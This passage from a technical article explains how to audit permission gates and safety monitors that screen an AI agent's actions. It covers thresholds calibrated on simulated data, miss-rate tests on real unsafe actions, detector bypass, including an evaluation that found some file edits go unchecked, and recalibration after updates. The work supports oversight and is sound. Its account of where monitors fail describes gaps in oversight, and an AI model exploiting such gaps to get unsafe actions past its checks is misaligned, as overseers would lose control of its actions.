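2. The origin of those examples: who collected and labelled them, when, from which version of the agent, and whether they came from the gate's own alerts. Several examples from one session count for less than the same number from separate sessions.
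3. The simulated share, including simulated scores, generated cases and labels from a model.
4. The threshold recomputed from the real cases alone.
5. The results of a test on real cases that the vendor did not use for training, choosing a detector or calibration.

In this example, the answers show that 40 of the 1,000 examples are real and that the vendor drew the other 960 scores from a fitted curve. The vendor's threshold is 0.34, but with 40 real examples and a 5% limit, it should be the second-lowest real score, 0.21. The vendor's gate therefore allows actions with scores from 0.21 to 0.34 that a gate calibrated on real cases would stop. If the vendor had a fixed policy of using the lower of the two thresholds, the limit would hold on average, provided that the 40 real cases are exchangeable with new ones.

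The buyer then runs the gate on 40 other real unsafe actions, and it misses seven. With a true miss rate of 5%, the expected number is two. The probability of seven or more is

1 − Σ C(40, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(40 − i), summed over i from 0 to 6,

which is about 0.3%. The observed miss rate is 17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 33%. Either the buyer had very bad luck or the true rate is above 5%.

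However, as Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues observe, developers usually test a single conformal predictor, and its true miss rate can exceed 5% without violating the guarantee, which holds only on average. If the vendor had calibrated on the 40 real examples alone, a valid procedure would produce seven or more misses in 40 about 2.8% of the time. With 1,000 real examples, that probability would be well below 1%. The result is therefore strong evidence against the vendor's claim.

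The test must also cover unsafe actions that never reach the detector. If a fifth of unsafe actions bypassed a detector that missed 5% of the rest, the system as a whole would miss 24%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of auto mode, used 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. It found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, particularly because auto mode does not check some file edits. The two rates describe different kinds of case, however, because of the ambiguous prompts.

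### How little ten cases reveal

With ten real unsafe actions, a gate with a true miss rate of 5% misses at least one 40% of the time and at least two 9% of the time. The buyer would therefore need to see three misses to reject a claimed 5% miss rate at the usual 5% significance level. A gate that misses 22% of unsafe actions, like the one with optimistic simulated scores in an earlier section, would pass this test 62% of the time.

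The table shows what tests of different sizes can detect when the claimed limit is 5%.

| Real unsafe cases | Misses needed to reject the claim | Chance of rejection if the true rate is 10% | Chance of rejection if the true rate is 22% | Upper 95% limit after no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 38% | 26% |
| 20 | 4 | 13% | 67% | 14% |
| 40 | 5 | 37% | 96% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 55% | over 99% | 3.0% |

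The last column gives the miss rate that the buyer can rule out after a perfect result. A gate that catches ten cases out of ten could still have a true miss rate of about one in four. Even a test with 100 cases detects a miss rate of twice the limit only about half the time, so passing is weak evidence that a gate meets its limit.

These probabilities assume independent cases and a rule for rejection that the buyer chose beforehand.

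### Recalibrating after an update

Bista and colleagues recommend that developers freeze the new version of a detector after any change, including a change to its prompt, and calibrate it on fresh cases before deploying it.

Fresh unsafe actions are harder to find than fresh legitimate emails. A developer can reuse old unsafe actions if the new detector has not trained on them and they are still exchangeable with the ones now arriving. The new detector has to score them again, so the developer must have kept the actions and not just their scores. If the agent has also changed, the old actions may no longer be representative, and the developer needs new ones.

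*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of past requests and on a new set with changed conditions. On the fixed set, the developer measures the share of requests for which the system's decision changes. If 12 of 1,000 requests get a different decision, the share is 1.2%, and someone can inspect all 12. This share is not an error rate, because a changed decision may be an improvement. It can also be zero while the new version fails on kinds of requests that the fixed set does not contain.

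*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a stricter loop for safety classifiers. When a monitor detects a change, the developer labels new cases and assigns each to training or calibration. The developer then tests candidate updates on a block of cases that no candidate has used. An update is accepted only if the updated classifier catches nearly as many unsafe cases as the classifier did before the change and stops few additional safe ones, with both tolerances fixed in advance. If every candidate fails, the developer labels more cases, up to a set budget, and retrains the underlying classifier if no candidate has passed by then.

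Trying many candidates on the same block makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose ten candidates each have a true miss rate of 15%. Each has about a 5% chance of missing two or fewer of 40 unsafe cases, an observed miss rate of 5% or less. If their results were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the ten did so. Results on the same cases are usually correlated, so the real probability is likely to be lower. The accepted version still needs a threshold set on cases that were not used to choose it.

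The old limit no longer applies while the developer collects labels for recalibration. Bista and colleagues stress that monitoring can trigger a fallback but cannot restore the guarantee. In the meantime, the developer could use a stricter threshold or send more actions for review, without claiming a numerical limit.

### Guarantees, estimates and synthetic results

Rahman and colleagues use the word "certificate" only when the calibration and test data are exchangeable or after they have recalibrated on labelled data from the new conditions. When they apply an old threshold to new conditions, they report "empirical budget compliance" instead. Developers could word their claims similarly.

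| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | On average over possible calibration sets, this procedure misses at most 5% of unsafe actions exchangeable with the 40 real ones used for calibration. |
| Estimate | This gate missed 7 of 40 other real unsafe actions, or 17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 33%. |
| Synthetic result | This gate missed 50 of 1,000 generated attacks. The result does not limit the miss rate for real attacks. |

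The guarantee should also specify the detector version and the period from which the real actions came, because it may no longer hold if either changes. An estimate needs the same details. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, including a study with paid testers and an analysis of real sessions. These results compare estimates and don't set an upper limit on the share of dangerous actions that auto mode will miss.
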